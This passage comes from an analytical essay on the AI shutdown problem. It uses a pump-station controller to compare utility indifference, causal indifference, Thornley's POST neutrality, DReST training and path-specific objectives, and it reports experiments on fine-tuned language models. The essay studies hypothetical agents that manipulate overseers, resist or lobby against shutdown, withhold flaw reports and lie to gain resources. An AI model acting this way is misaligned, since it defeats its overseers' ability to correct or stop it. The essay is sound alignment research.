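| Before the check: report | 9.9 | 7.9 |
| Before the check: advocacy | 7.9 | 7.9 |
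| Flaw found: silence | 6 | 6 |
| Flaw found: report | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Causal indifference removes both the incentive to connect a misleading gauge and the incentive to set up accurate reporting. In this example, the controller always prefers to report nothing.

The controller does prepare better for shutdown, because the shutdown case now counts in its own right. It would give up 0.1 to avoid a loss of 50 after shutdown, so it would open a bypass to the hospital. It would also warn the engineer about the tank if the engineer could then send a water truck. It would give this warning to make the shutdown go well, and would be indifferent to whether it also changed the engineer's mind. It would still have no reason to mention a water main that will burst if the plan runs, because its normal utility gives the main little weight and the message's only other use is to bring about a press, which gains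 the controller nothing.

Carey and Everitt conclude that causal indifference gives the agent no incentive to inform the human properly. The example in their appendix, where both causal and utility indifference fail, involves manipulation rather than silence. A human operator is equally likely to want the system shut down or left on, and asks for what they want unless the system manipulates them. A manipulated operator may not ask for shutdown even when they want it. Manipulation also adds a little to the system's own reward, whatever the operator then does. Under either design, the system manipulates the operator and then obeys the instruction it receives. The operator's expected utility is −1/4, whereas shutting the system down would have given 0. The system manipulates for the small reward, and the change in the operator's instruction is a side effect that neither objective counts.

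Their positive results for the two designs therefore need a strong assumption, that the actions each design favours always leave the human vigilant. A vigilant human asks for shutdown whenever letting the agent continue looks worse on the information they have. Under this assumption and some further conditions, each design provably keeps the human in control, but neither does anything to make the assumption true.

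One of Taylor's own objections is that the agent can regain an incentive to argue. The objective counts the cases in which the button has jammed, and in some of those the humans have tried to press it, failed and turned to other means, such as bombs. That reduces the agent's normal utility, so it has reason to manipulate people into leaving it alone after the button fails. At the pump station, the engineer could cut the power by hand. Suppose that the engineer would do this after some fraction of failed presses, and that arguing still reduces attempted presses from one night in two to one in five. The agent then does better by arguing than by staying silent once that fraction exceeds about one in 24. Carey and Everitt's version may be less exposed to this problem because it intervenes on the human's instruction instead of the switch, but only if its variable for the instruction covers every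 way of ordering a stop.

Taylor notes that the agent also acts as if the button's state were unrelated to what people intend, so it would accept bets that make sense only if this were true. For example, a controller might bet at even odds that the pumps will keep running while the engineer is reaching for the switch.

A reader of *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, a forum post that develops a related idea of Chris Olah's, gave an example in which an agent with this kind of objective ignores evidence about whether its button will be pressed. A fair coin determines whether the press will happen. The agent sees the coin and then makes either a paperclip, which has value only if the button is pressed, or a staple, which has value only if it isn't. If the paperclip is worth 2 and the staple 1, following the coin would yield 1.5 on average and always making paperclips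 would yield 1. But the agent's objective scores following the coin at 0.75 and always making paperclips at 1, so the agent ignores the coin and makes paperclips. Another reader replied that this is what the designers asked for, since the coin matters only through the button. The first reader had wanted an agent that could notice signs of a coming shutdown and start winding down safely without trying to influence the decision. If the engineer told a causally indifferent controller that a shutdown at midnight was likely, it would not adjust its preparations.

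### How exact the payment has to be

Both designs remove the incentive to argue by making two quantities equal, and an incentive returns if they differ. Suppose the designers set the fixed value for shutdown too low, at 8 − d. Silence is then worth 8 − 0.5d, since the engineer presses on half the nights, and advocacy is worth 7.92 − 0.2d. Advocacy is better when d exceeds about 0.27, which corresponds to the 7.73 threshold in the earlier example. If the penalty for speaking is 0.01 instead of 0.1, advocacy is better when d exceeds about 0.027.

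If the value is too high, the agent gains by exaggerating the fault report, as in the earlier example, and there is even less room for error.

| Cost of speaking | Arguing pays if shutdown is worth less than | A false alarm pays if shutdown is worth more than | Width of the safe range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.73 | 8.07 | 0.33 |
| 0.01 | 7.973 | 8.007 | 0.033 |
| 0.001 | 7.9973 | 8.0007 | 0.0033 |

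A correction that the agent recalculates for each action tolerates slightly larger errors. If the correction is too low by the same d for every action, advocacy benefits the agent when d is above 0.33 if speaking lowers its utility by 0.1, and when d is above 0.033 if speaking lowers it by 0.01. With either kind of correction, making the utility loss from speaking ten times smaller also makes the tolerable error ten times smaller.

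Holtman simulated an agent that can lobby its overseers. The people in his toy world come to dislike petrol cars and, if left alone, press a "stop petrol car production" button at the end of the sixth time step. The agent earns 2 for each petrol car it builds before the press and loses 2 for each one after it. An electric car always earns 1. In each step the agent can build ten cars, or build nine and lobby for an earlier or later press. Holtman varied how many steps one round of lobbying moves the press. With no correction, the agent lobbied for delay at every setting above zero. When each round moved the press by 1.5 steps or more, the press never came during the factory's 25-step life.

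He then changed the reward for an electric car built after the press, with lobbying power fixed at 0.6. He tried seven values, and the agent didn't lobby only when the reward was 2, the same as the reward for a petrol car built before the press. At 1.5 the agent lobbied for delay, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier press.

When the button is pressed, Holtman's correction gives the agent the reward it could have gained from that point without a press, minus the reward it can expect after one. The correction in Soares and colleagues' design is instead an average over the cases with no press. If the pump station controller's plan were flawed one night, Holtman's correction would give it the value of that flawed plan, so it couldn't gain by having the engineer press the button on bad nights. With this correction, the factory agent didn't lobby at any of the five levels of power for which Holtman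 shows results. When he multiplied the correction by 0.9, the agent began to lobby for delay again, though only weakly. But the reduced correction also discouraged it from building a second assembly line that nobody could stop.

Small changes to the formula can also make the agent lobby for the button press. One variant dropped the two "given that" conditions and calculated the payment from the step before the press. If the agent had just lobbied and built nine petrol cars, those cars counted for 18 in one half of the calculation and −18 in the other, which gave the agent an unintended bonus of 36. Because the agent discounted later rewards, an earlier bonus was worth more to it, and when its lobbying power was high it urged people to press the button sooner.

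Even an exact correction removes only the agent's interest in whether the button is pressed. Holtman reports that an agent can provably meet all the formal conditions and still do some "lobbying for other reasons". If the normal utility rewards the pump controller for a good reputation with the city council, the controller will defend its record to the engineer, and that may prevent a button press.

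### When speech costs nothing

When the speaking cost is zero, neither objective favours silence any longer. Under causal indifference, silence, reporting and advocacy are all worth 8 before the check and all worth 6 after the controller finds a flaw. Utility indifference still favours setting up reports in advance, now at 10, but it ranks silence and advocacy equally. Once the controller knows about the flaw, utility indifference ranks all three equally. Neither objective then gives the controller a reason to choose between warning the engineer, arguing and keeping quiet.

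In Holtman's simulation, a small change in production was enough to end the agent's indifference. His corrected agent could press the button itself or disable it permanently, and he varied how doing so affected that step's car production. If production stayed the same, the agent was indifferent between leaving the button alone, pressing it and disabling it. It left the button alone if production fell by 1 per cent and interfered if production rose by 1 per cent. Holtman recommends building the button so that interfering with it uses up substantial resources. That is feasible for a switch behind a locked door, but much harder for speech, because the controller needs to send the engineer messages to do its job.

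Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, found the same sensitivity in a simpler version of utility indifference, which compensates the system for shutdown only after it has reached a point where the human can order one. In his game there is a 10 per cent chance that an error has reversed a sign in the system's reward function. The human can give orders with a positive expected result if avoiding human control leaves the system trivially worse off, but not if it leaves the system trivially better off. Carey thinks the second case is just as realistic as the first, since the system might find another use for the hardware of the shutdown button. He adds that if designers keep a system exactly indifferent, the action it prefers will often be undefined.

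The designers could add a rule for breaking ties. Carey considers having the system defer to the human whenever it is indifferent, but rejects the idea because the system would be indifferent whenever its actions could change the chance of shutdown. It would defer so often that giving it autonomy would have little point. Holtman needs a fixed rule for his proofs, and gives the example of choosing the shortest sequence of commands and breaking any remaining ties alphabetically. The pump controller's shortest option is to send no message, so under that rule it would never warn the engineer about the flaw.

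## Preference gaps, where the agent will not pay to argue

The designs so far make running and shutdown worth exactly the same to the agent, so a small error in either value can lead it to argue again. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between the two, even if one becomes slightly better or worse. Such an agent must have incomplete preferences. Standard expected utility theory assumes that rational agents have complete preferences, meaning that given any two options, they either prefer one or rate them exactly equal.

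### The theorem and the paid offers

Thornley's 2024 paper on the shutdown problem includes a theorem about shutdown-influencing states, in which the agent can prevent a press, cause one or leave the button alone. Thorstad sets out its six conditions. In plain words:

1. The agent's preference between two options doesn't depend on what else is available.
2. Its preferences are transitive, so if it likes X at least as much as Y and Y at least as much as Z, it likes X at least as much as Z.
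3. It likes a higher chance of the better of two outcomes at least as much as a lower chance.
4. It doesn't mind a shift of probability between outcomes that it rates equal.
5. It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards from them.
6. It doesn't care whether it has tampered with the button, only about what follows.

If such an agent prefers what it expects without a button press to what it expects after one, it will reliably try to prevent the press. If it has the opposite preference, it will reliably try to cause one. It can reliably leave the button alone only if it has no preference between the two.

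Thorstad questions the sixth condition. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something foul than leave it on the pavement, but drops it when told to. An agent that respected people's wishes could likewise dislike tampering with the shutdown button once asked to shut down, even if it would otherwise have preferred to stay on. Thornley thinks it would be hard to train this dislike reliably. Thorstad answers that designers need to train it separately only if the agent is already inclined to defy such requests.

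An online post, *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, reaches a similar conclusion from the behaviour that designers want. Suppose the pump controller can give up a little value to have the shutdown button pressed, or to keep it unpressed. The engineer wants it to do neither, but does want it to spend effort on turning a flawed plan, worth 6, into a sound one, worth 10. If the controller had complete preferences, doing neither would mean that it rated a flawed run and a sound run each equal to shutdown. It would then rate the two runs equal and make no effort to improve the plan. A controller that behaves as the engineer wants therefore can't have complete preferences.

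Utility indifference avoids this contradiction by making the utility added for shutdown depend on what the agent has done. Thornley adds no such utility and accepts that the agent's preferences are incomplete.

### From a gap to a rule about costs

Suppose someone has no preference between a job as a lawyer and a job as a park ranger. If she rated them exactly equal, an extra £500 a year for the lawyer's job would make her prefer it. If she still has no preference after the raise, even though she would prefer the lawyer's job with the £500 to the same job without it, she has a preference gap between the two jobs.

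In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, Thornley (2025) proposes training agents to have gaps of this kind between trajectories of different lengths. A trajectory is a complete course of events, and its length is how long the agent runs before it shuts down. The condition, which he calls Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST), also requires the agent to have preferences between many pairs of trajectories of the same length. At the pump station, a night is short if the engineer presses the button and long if the plan runs. A POST controller prefers a long night with a sound plan to a long night with a flawed one, but has no preference between either of these and a short night.

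"Preference" here describes behaviour. An agent prefers X to Y if it always picks X, and has no preference if it chooses between them at random. *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* uses a different test, where an agent has no preference if it won't give up either option to get the other. Designers need an agent that passes this second test, but Thornley's training method rewards random choice. In a comment on the post, he calls it a hypothesis that the two behaviours will occur together in artificial agents, as they do in people.

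Random choice raises the worry that a POST agent might toss a coin over whether to resist shutdown. Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world never faces a straight choice between a short trajectory and a long one, because it should give some probability to every length whatever it does. An agent that gave a length zero probability could never revise that figure, whatever evidence it saw, and would accept absurd bets against that length. A competent agent's options are therefore lotteries over the same lengths with different probabilities. For example, resisting might leave a 1 per cent chance of early shutdown, while not resisting might leave a 99 per cent chance.

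To get a rule for these lotteries from POST, Thornley first extends POST from single trajectories to lotteries, using three conditions that he expects competent agents to meet. The agent then has preferences only between lotteries that cover the same trajectory lengths. The next condition concerns giving something up to change the odds. He imagines an ice cream shop that gives away a free cone and spins a wheel to pick the flavour. A customer who has no preference among the flavours won't pay the seller a dollar to bias the wheel. It would be strange if he were happy to let the wheel decide on Monday, when he could simply choose, but paid to bias it on Tuesday.

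Together these give Neutrality, which is roughly that the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between different lengths. More exactly, suppose two options can lead to the same set of lengths. If the agent likes the first at least as much as the second given each length, and strictly more given some length, it always chooses the first, whatever the probabilities of the lengths.

Neutrality leaves many choices open, because one option may be better given a short run and the other given a long one. Thornley therefore derives a stronger condition, Neutrality+. Write u(X given l) for the expected utility of option X if the trajectory has length l. An ordinary maximiser ranks options by the first of these sums and a neutral+ agent by the second:

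Ordinary: Σ P(l given X) × u(X given l)

Neutral+: Σ u(X given l)

The agent acts as if nothing it does could change how long it will run, though it may know that this is false. Thornley considers this an advantage over proposals to give an agent the false belief that shutdown is impossible, since the agent might discover that the belief is false or distort its other beliefs to fit it.

The second sum makes sense only if utilities for runs of different lengths share a scale. Designers set the scale by training the agent to be indifferent between particular pairs of gambles. For example, if it is indifferent between an even chance of an extra dollar in a short run and an even chance of an extra dollar in a long one, those two dollars count equally. By choosing other pairs, designers can make the agent weigh short and long runs as if the runs had any fixed probabilities the designers like.

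The proof of Neutrality+ uses small transfers. Suppose option X is worth 4 given a short run and 10 given a long one, and Y is worth 5 and 7. X has the larger sum, 14 against 12, but Neutrality doesn't settle the choice because Y is better given a short run.

1. Construct an option A worth 4 and 9. X is as good as A given a short run and better given a long one, so by Neutrality the agent prefers X to A.
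2. Move utility in A from the long run to the short one, a little at a time, until it is worth 5.5 and 7.5. The common scale, together with a weak form of the standard independence axiom, makes the agent indifferent to each transfer.
3. The adjusted option beats Y given either length, so by Neutrality the agent prefers it to Y.
4. By transitivity, the agent prefers X to Y.

Neutrality+ gives the agent complete preferences over lotteries that cover the same trajectory lengths, and Thornley expects the agent to face only such lotteries in deployment. The preference gap therefore matters in training, where the agent learns to ignore the probabilities of different lengths. In deployment, the agent can be exactly indifferent between two messages to its overseer, but if either has a slight advantage, it will choose that one.

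### Arguments that cost something

With the pump controller's earlier figures, and an engineer who occasionally misses a report, Neutrality+ gives these sums.

| Choice | Given shutdown | Given that the plan runs | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the check: silence | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Before the check: report | 0 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Before the check: advocacy | 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Flaw found: silence | 0 | 6 | 6 |
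| Flaw found: report | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Flaw found: advocacy | 0 | 5.9 | 5.9 |

Neutrality alone rules out advocacy, because silence is better if the plan runs and no worse if it doesn't. The controller won't give up even 0.1 to cut the chance of a press from 50 to 20 per cent. The value the designers assign to shutdown doesn't matter here either, since setting it at 5 or −5 changes every sum in the table by the same amount and leaves the ranking unchanged. With an ordinary maximiser and a fixed reward for shutdown, they had to set the reward between 7.73 and 8.07.

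The reports are the same as under utility indifference. The controller spends resources on accurate reporting before the check but says nothing afterwards, whether the plan is flawed or sound.

Thornley acknowledges that neutral agents manage the news in this way. In his example, an agent that earns money for its user can build a robot before a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, the robot will resist a shutdown that would probably cost the agent a further $3. Building the robot raises the agent's expected earnings given the longer run from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves them at $2 given the shorter one, so a neutral agent builds the robot if it is free. If the robot costs $1, the sum of the two expected earnings falls from $4.50 to $3.33, so a neutral+ agent doesn't build it. It would still build a robot that cost less than about 42 cents.

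He gives several reasons to expect little trouble in practice. The agent has to bind itself before the news arrives, because afterwards it won't spend resources to resist. Binding itself also takes resources, and designers can make it take more. The method that takes the fewest resources will probably be conspicuous, so people can step in. If it isn't, the agent will most likely commit itself to shutting down on all but the very best news, which he considers fairly benign.

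These arguments work less well for speech. An agent that can't bind itself in advance won't fight a shutdown after good news, but it won't report a flaw after bad news either. Connecting a gauge on the engineer's desk lowers the controller's utility by 0.1 but can raise its average by almost 2, so the penalty doesn't deter it. The gauge is also easy to notice but doesn't look suspicious. In the earlier example with two gauges, a neutral controller would also connect the one that leads the engineer to stop the safer plans. Shutting down on all but the best news would leave the pumps running on nights of hard pumping, which the controller rates as the best news, even though an old main may burst. The engineer could still stop the pumps on such a night, and the controller wouldn't give up utility to prevent it, but the engineer would need some other way to learn of the danger.

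Neutral+ agents do better with warnings about shutdown itself. If an unannounced shutdown would cause a loss of 50 at the hospital and a warning would prevent it, the sum is −50 + 8 = −42 without the warning and 0 + 7.9 = 7.9 with it. The controller therefore sends the warning, which it would have withheld under utility indifference.

The agent will also report a fault if the report helps while the plan is running. If the engineer can send a crew to reinforce the weak main without stopping the pumps, and this raises the flawed plan's value from 6 to 9, reporting is worth 8.9 and staying silent is worth 6. So whether the agent reports the flaw depends on whether the best remedy is a repair or a shutdown.

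The same reasoning allows some persuasion that the engineer wouldn't welcome. A neutral controller has no reason to argue for staying on as such, but it has reason to argue for more electricity, a larger budget or a looser safety limit if these increase the water it delivers given that it runs. A reader of *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* imagined a money-making AI that persuades the government to pay a monthly stipend to everyone who runs such an AI, including its owner. The stipend could be legitimate earnings or a bribe to keep the AI switched on. Another reader suggested inspecting the AI's reasoning to see whether it had counted the lower chance of shutdown in the stipend's favour. A neutral agent would lobby for the stipend even though it gave no weight to the lower chance of shutdown.

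Thornley discusses a physical case of this kind, in which a paperclip-making agent builds its factory on top of the shutdown button because that is the most convenient site. He proposes installing several independent ways of shutting the agent down, so that it is very unlikely to block them all by accident. This helps much less when the agent interferes by talking to people. A controller that reassures the engineer while asking for a larger budget affects every button at once, because the same person decides whether to press any of them.

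Thornley also considers an agent that takes its own survival as evidence of its power. In his example, an agent that allows shutdown expects to make one paperclip if it is shut down and three if it keeps running. An agent that resists expects to make none if it is shut down and ten if it keeps running, because surviving would show that it is powerful. A neutral+ agent would resist, since 0 + 10 is more than 1 + 3. Thornley expects such an agent to put very little effort into resisting, because success with little effort is even stronger evidence of power, and so it will almost certainly fail. That may be right for locks and cables, where success takes resources, but one well-chosen sentence might work with almost no effort.

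Designers also have to say what counts as shutdown. Thornley would define it as the receipt of a specific signal. A trajectory in which a car hits a robot then has the same length as one in which the robot crosses the road safely, as long as the signal comes at the same time in both, so a neutral robot has reason to look before crossing. But if the engineer cuts the power at the mains without sending the signal, that also counts as an accident, and the controller would have reason to argue against it, even if doing so set back its other goals somewhat.

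### Arguments that cost nothing

Thornley expects that resisting shutdown will nearly always use at least some time, energy or computing power. He calls this condition Resisting Shutdown is Costly, and proves that a neutral agent never resists when it holds. But if a machine already exchanges messages with its overseer all night, adding a sentence against shutdown may take almost no extra resources. Arguing could even take less effort than not arguing if the standard status message is longer.

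If the controller loses nothing by speaking, silence, a report and advocacy all have a sum of 6 once it has found the flaw. Neutrality and Neutrality+ don't settle which it chooses. Under Thornley's rule for such cases, Maximality, the agent chooses at random among the options that it doesn't disprefer to any other. In his comment on *What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, he mentions another possible tie-breaker, where the agent sticks with an option it already has. Designers could also have the agent break ties by choosing the option that changes the chance of a press least. The next table applies these rules once the controller has checked its plan, assuming that the engineer responds to each kind of message as before.

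| Rule for ties | Flawed plans that run | Sound plans that the engineer stops |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice among silence, report and advocacy | 43% | 23% |
| Stay with a default of silence | 50% | 50% |
| Stay with a default of reporting | 0% | 0% |
| Least change in the chance of a press, compared with silence | 50% | 50% |

Random choice does better than silence only because one message in three is an honest report. The controller could also send a false all-clear without giving anything up. If it added that message to the draw and the engineer believed it, 58 per cent of flawed plans would run. An engineer who found this out would stop believing the honest reports as well.

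A default of reporting works perfectly, but only while the agent gives up nothing by reporting. The rule against influence is the closest of the four to the strict view that any argument against shutdown is a breach, and like that view, it forbids an honest report of a flaw.

Designers could instead make the tie less likely by giving the controller a small preference about what it says. Thornley's scheme allows this because POST permits almost any preferences between trajectories of the same length. He suggests training agents to dislike resisting shutdown, and adds that even a weak and patchy dislike would help, since it gives the agent a small reason not to resist. A small reward for honest reports would work in the same way. If the plan is flawed and speaking carries a penalty of 0.1, a reward of just over 0.1 would get a neutral controller to report the flaw. An ordinary maximiser would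 need a reward of more than 4.72, the value it expects from arguing. The neutral controller doesn't have to weigh honesty against staying on, so a fairly weak preference for honesty could be enough. The designers would still have to teach it which messages count as honest, including how to classify those that are true but slanted.

*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem* describes another way for an agent to exploit influence that it can use without giving anything up, which its author calls trammelling. The agent causes shutdown in some runs that would have gone badly and prevents it in an equal share of runs that will go well, so the overall chance of a press stays the same but the remaining runs are better. At the pump station, the controller would urge the engineer to press the button on nights it rates as bad and to leave it alone on nights it rates as good. One reader asked why this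 matters if the total doesn't change. Another replied that people would get shutdowns they didn't want and miss some that they did want.

Thornley answered that trammelling can turn a preference gap into a preference but can't reverse a preference that the agent already has. An agent that must give something up to resist shutdown already prefers not to resist. It has no such preference against arguing if it gives up nothing by doing so, and trammelling could then make it prefer to argue.

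### Training agents to be neutral

In *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) tested a way of training agents to satisfy POST. The agents collected coins on small grids. In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent entered a square that delayed the end by four more, which let it reach the most valuable coin.

Their reward scheme, Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories or DReST, groups runs on the same grid into a series. In run i of a series, the agent's reward for a coin of value c is

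λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 (they used 0.9), N is how many earlier runs in the series had the same length as this one, k is the number of lengths available, and m is the most coins the agent could have collected in a run of this length. Suppose that two lengths are available and the first two runs were both long. In the third run, the scheme multiplies the agent's coins by 0.9 if the run is long and by about 1.11 if it is short. The agent can't tell which run of the series it is in, so it can't alternate between lengths. The authors prove that its best policy is to choose between the lengths at random with equal probability and collect as many coins as it can for the chosen length.

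They trained each agent on 2,048 series of 64 runs and scored it on neutrality and usefulness. Neutrality is the randomness of the agent's choice of length, with a maximum of 1 when two lengths are available. Usefulness is the share of the coins available for the chosen length that the agent collects. Agents with the DReST reward scored 0.99 for neutrality and 0.90 for usefulness. Agents with an ordinary reward scored 0.20 for neutrality and 0.94 for usefulness, and went for the delay square almost every time. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin for one length was worth between a tenth and ten times as much as the coin for the other, so designers may not need to estimate m very precisely. However, the agents could not pay to change the odds of an early end, and they left that test to later work.

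In a 2026 follow-up, Carissa Cullen, Thornley and others first trained neural-network agents with two standard algorithms and tested them on grids the agents hadn't seen. The DReST agents scored about 0.75 and 0.77 for neutrality, while the ordinary agents scored 0. The DReST agents were also 11 and 17 per cent more useful, possibly because random choice kept them from fitting the training grids too closely.

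The team then fine-tuned four open language models on 2,048 written prompts. Each prompt described a task, such as analysing a dataset, and the model chose when it would shut down and how good its work would be. After DReST training, the models' neutrality on new kinds of task was between 0.65 and 0.88, compared with 0.06 or less after training with an ordinary reward. Nearly all of their choices were the best available for the shutdown time they had chosen.

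A harder test used 500 prompts of a kind not used in training. In one, a model summarising a legal case had a 65 per cent chance of an early shutdown. It could cut this to 25 per cent by spending time on a script to manage its running time, but its summary would then score two points less whenever the shutdown came. This raised its expected score from 5.1 to 5.5, so an ordinary maximiser would do it but a neutral agent wouldn't. In a second set of 300 prompts, the gain in expected score was smaller, typically 0.4 points. The figures below are the percentage of answers in which the model accepted a lower score for a given shutdown time in order to influence its shutdown.

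| Model | Main test, ordinary reward | Main test, DReST | Small-gain test, ordinary reward | Small-gain test, DReST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87 | 68 | 71 | 45 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98 | 93 | 91 | 73 |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86 | 66 | 76 | 48 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94 | 75 | 93 | 71 |

Unwillingness to pay carried over only partly to the new setting. In the main test, all four models still paid about two-thirds of the time or more, whereas a neutral agent would never pay. The team checked whether the training had simply made every choice more random. Randomness could push a rate towards 50 per cent but not below it, and two of the models fell below 50 per cent on the small-gain test. The models also still took the action in at least 95 per cent of answers when it improved their score without lowering it at either shutdown time. These figures come from an October 2026 update, which reported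 experiments that the team reran with larger models after finding that the order of the options had partly driven some of its earlier language-model results.

None of the tests involved persuading anyone. In one of the small-gain prompts, the model could gain running time by sending a request for extra computing priority, but it only picked that option from a menu. It didn't write the request, and no overseer read it. The models that gave up the least score for running time might still argue freely for more time in conversation, where arguing doesn't lower their score.

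### What neutrality costs in performance

Thorstad objects that training of this kind takes away too much of an agent's usefulness. He compares a neutral agent to someone who reasons that he shouldn't pay his taxes because he will be better off with the money whether or not he goes to jail. This reasoning ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. A neutral agent likewise does its best for each length of run and ignores what it could do to make a longer run more likely.

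He illustrates the loss with a grid on which a run lasts two steps, or five if the agent enters the delay square. An agent with an ordinary reward learns to enter that square and collects both coins. A DReST agent does so only half the time, however much the later coin is worth, so the loss has no upper limit. The DReST agent would still score perfectly on the team's measure of usefulness, which compares the coins it collects with the most available for the run length it chose. The finding that DReST agents were more useful on unseen grids therefore doesn't answer his objection. Thornley and colleagues also found that DReST agents learn about as quickly as ordinary ones, but this doesn't answer it either, because it concerns how much training the agents need.

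Thornley answers a very similar argument in a footnote. In an example from the philosopher James Joyce, a shady character asks for $10 to protect your parked car. Whether or not your windscreen gets smashed, you would rather have kept the $10, but you should still pay because paying makes the damage much less likely. Thornley points out that this reasoning relies on your preferring the loss of $10 to a smashed windscreen. A POST agent has no such preference for a longer run, so it makes no mistake by its own standards. Thorstad could accept this and still object that the agent's designers do have that preference.

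Thornley also argues that neutral agents can be useful in ordinary work because their choices there are always between lotteries covering the same lengths. For instance, they can make long-term investments. If one option earns $1 now and nothing later, and another earns nothing now and $3 later, a neutral+ agent takes the second, because its short-run and long-run earnings add up to 0 + 3, compared with 1 + 1 for the first. But the agent's weights for short and long runs are fixed in advance, so a neutral+ controller, like a causally indifferent one, wouldn't adjust its plans to news of a likely shutdown.

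He concedes that neutral agents will also be reckless. In his example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working or $2 by stealing, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. The chance that it is shut down before it can earn the $100 is 99 per cent if it steals and 1 per cent if it works. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns more both if it is shut down ($2 rather than $1) and if it is not ($102 rather than $101). For the same reason, a neutral controller might lie to the engineer to get a little more electricity, even if the engineer was almost sure to find out and shut it down.

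Thornley replies that the user can then do that, and retrain the agent to care about not stealing. On his account, designers have to get only POST right on the first attempt and can correct everything else afterwards. This argument is strong when the first bad choice is a small theft, but the engineer has to discover the lie before anyone can correct it, and a neutral controller won't give up anything to help the engineer discover it.

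## Objectives that leave out the route through persuasion

A neutral controller won't give up anything to stay on, but it will lie to the engineer for extra electricity, because its objective still counts what it gains by lying. When a message helps the controller by changing the engineer's mind, designers can instead write an objective that leaves out that causal route. The controller may then say anything, including that the pumps should stay on, because it gains nothing from being believed. Causal indifference leaves out only the route through the shutdown order. The general method lets designers choose the route, and their choice strongly affects what the controller says.

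### The pump station as a diagram

A causal influence diagram is a drawing of a decision problem. Each variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the first directly affects the second. The arrows never form a loop. Everitt and colleagues use decision nodes for what the agent chooses, utility nodes for what its objective rewards and structure nodes for everything else. An arrow into a decision node shows what the agent knows when it chooses. To work out what would happen if someone set a variable to a particular value, one deletes the arrows into it, gives it that value and follows the remaining arrows forward.

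The pump controller chooses its pump settings and its message, and its utility is the water delivered. Three routes connect them:

- message → engineer's belief about the plan → button → water delivered
- message → effort taken from the pumps → water delivered
- pump settings → flow in the mains → water delivered

The alarm also has an arrow into the engineer's belief, and the result of the controller's check has an arrow into its decision.

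Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows an instrumental control incentive on a variable exactly when a path of arrows runs from the decision, through that variable, to a utility node. The engineer's belief and the button each lie on such a path. Because the test uses no numbers, it can be applied even though nobody could supply exact ones for a person's beliefs, but it can't show how strong an incentive is.

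Their example is a system that recommends posts and earns a reward for each click. Its posts change users' opinions, and opinions affect clicks, so the system may earn more by making users more emotional and easier to predict. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model of the user predicts. Changes in opinion then no longer affect the reward, so the system has no incentive to cause them. This requires the model to predict what the user would have clicked on with their original opinions. If it learns from users whose opinions the system has already shifted, those shifts affect the reward again.

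### Holding the delicate part still

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) turn this repair into a general method in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. They call part of the world "delicate" if it is both subtle, meaning hard to write a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate influence on it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. A state can be subtle because no acceptable ranking of its values exists, because designers don't trust themselves to describe the ranking, or because they want to keep roles apart, as when judges apply the law without regard to the political consequences. The engineer's belief about tonight's plan seems delicate for the last two reasons. A true belief is better than a false one, but the designers can't tell in advance which plans are flawed, and the judgement is supposed to be the engineer's.

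The agent then scores each possible act as follows:

1. Choose a default act, such as sending no message.
2. Forecast how the delicate state would develop after the default. Farquhar and colleagues call this its natural distribution.
3. Work out what the act under consideration would do to everything else, but use the delicate state from the forecast.
4. Add up the reward.

If Z(a) is the delicate state that follows from act a, and ā is the default act, the difference from an ordinary objective is small:

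Ordinary: E[U(a, Z(a))]

Path-specific: E[U(a, Z(ā))]

No choice of a can change Z(ā), so the agent has no incentive to control the delicate state. Farquhar and colleagues say designers can make the forecast by simulating a default policy they trust, using a rule for how the state usually changes, or assuming that the state stays as it is. An inaccurate forecast doesn't restore the incentive, as long as the forecast doesn't depend on what the agent does.

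In the first example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path gives a reward of 1. The short path gives 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can barge the person into a river. An ordinary agent barges and gets 10. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate, so the agent calculates as if the person stays on the path whatever it does. In that calculation, barging doesn't clear the short path, so the agent takes the long one and gets 1.

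Farquhar and colleagues also tested agents that act at random a tenth of the time. These sometimes knocked the person into the river by accident, and the path-specific agent then took the short path, because its calculation starts from where the person actually is. They consider this flexibility an advantage. But the agent has no reason to help the person out of the river. Likewise, a controller with this kind of objective would have no reason to correct an engineer who already believes a flawed plan is sound.

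### Where to cut the route

The pump controller's designers could treat either the button or the engineer's belief as delicate. Suppose, with the earlier figures, that the controller has found a flaw. Running is worth 6, and speaking lowers that value by 0.1. Sending a crew to reinforce the weak main would raise it to 9. The forecast probability that the engineer presses the button is one half. A false story about a power shortage would get the controller extra electricity worth 1.

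| Message | Button held at its forecast | Belief held at its forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 3 |
| Argument for staying on | 2.95 | 2.95 |
| Report of the weak main, to get a crew | 4.45 | 2.95 |
| False story, to get electricity | 3.45 | 2.95 |

Both versions remove the reason to argue against shutdown. Holding only the button fixed leaves the controller's other reasons to influence the engineer in place, as neutrality did, so the controller asks for the crew or, if it can't, tells the false story. Holding the engineer's belief fixed removes the reasons to lie for electricity and to ask for repairs. It also removes the reason to warn that a shutdown will empty the hospital's tank, because the warning can bring a water truck only by changing what the engineer believes.

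The objective also has to leave out influence other than speech. In their general diagram, Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows into the delicate state from the agent's actions and from the other parts of the world that those actions can change. If the designers removed only the arrow from the message, the controller could still reassure the engineer by repairing the visible leaks first.

### A reason to send the message

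If the objective holds the engineer's belief fixed, the controller gains nothing from being believed. Most messages have no other benefit, so if sending them takes any effort, the controller prefers to stay silent. Designers who want reports have to reward them separately.

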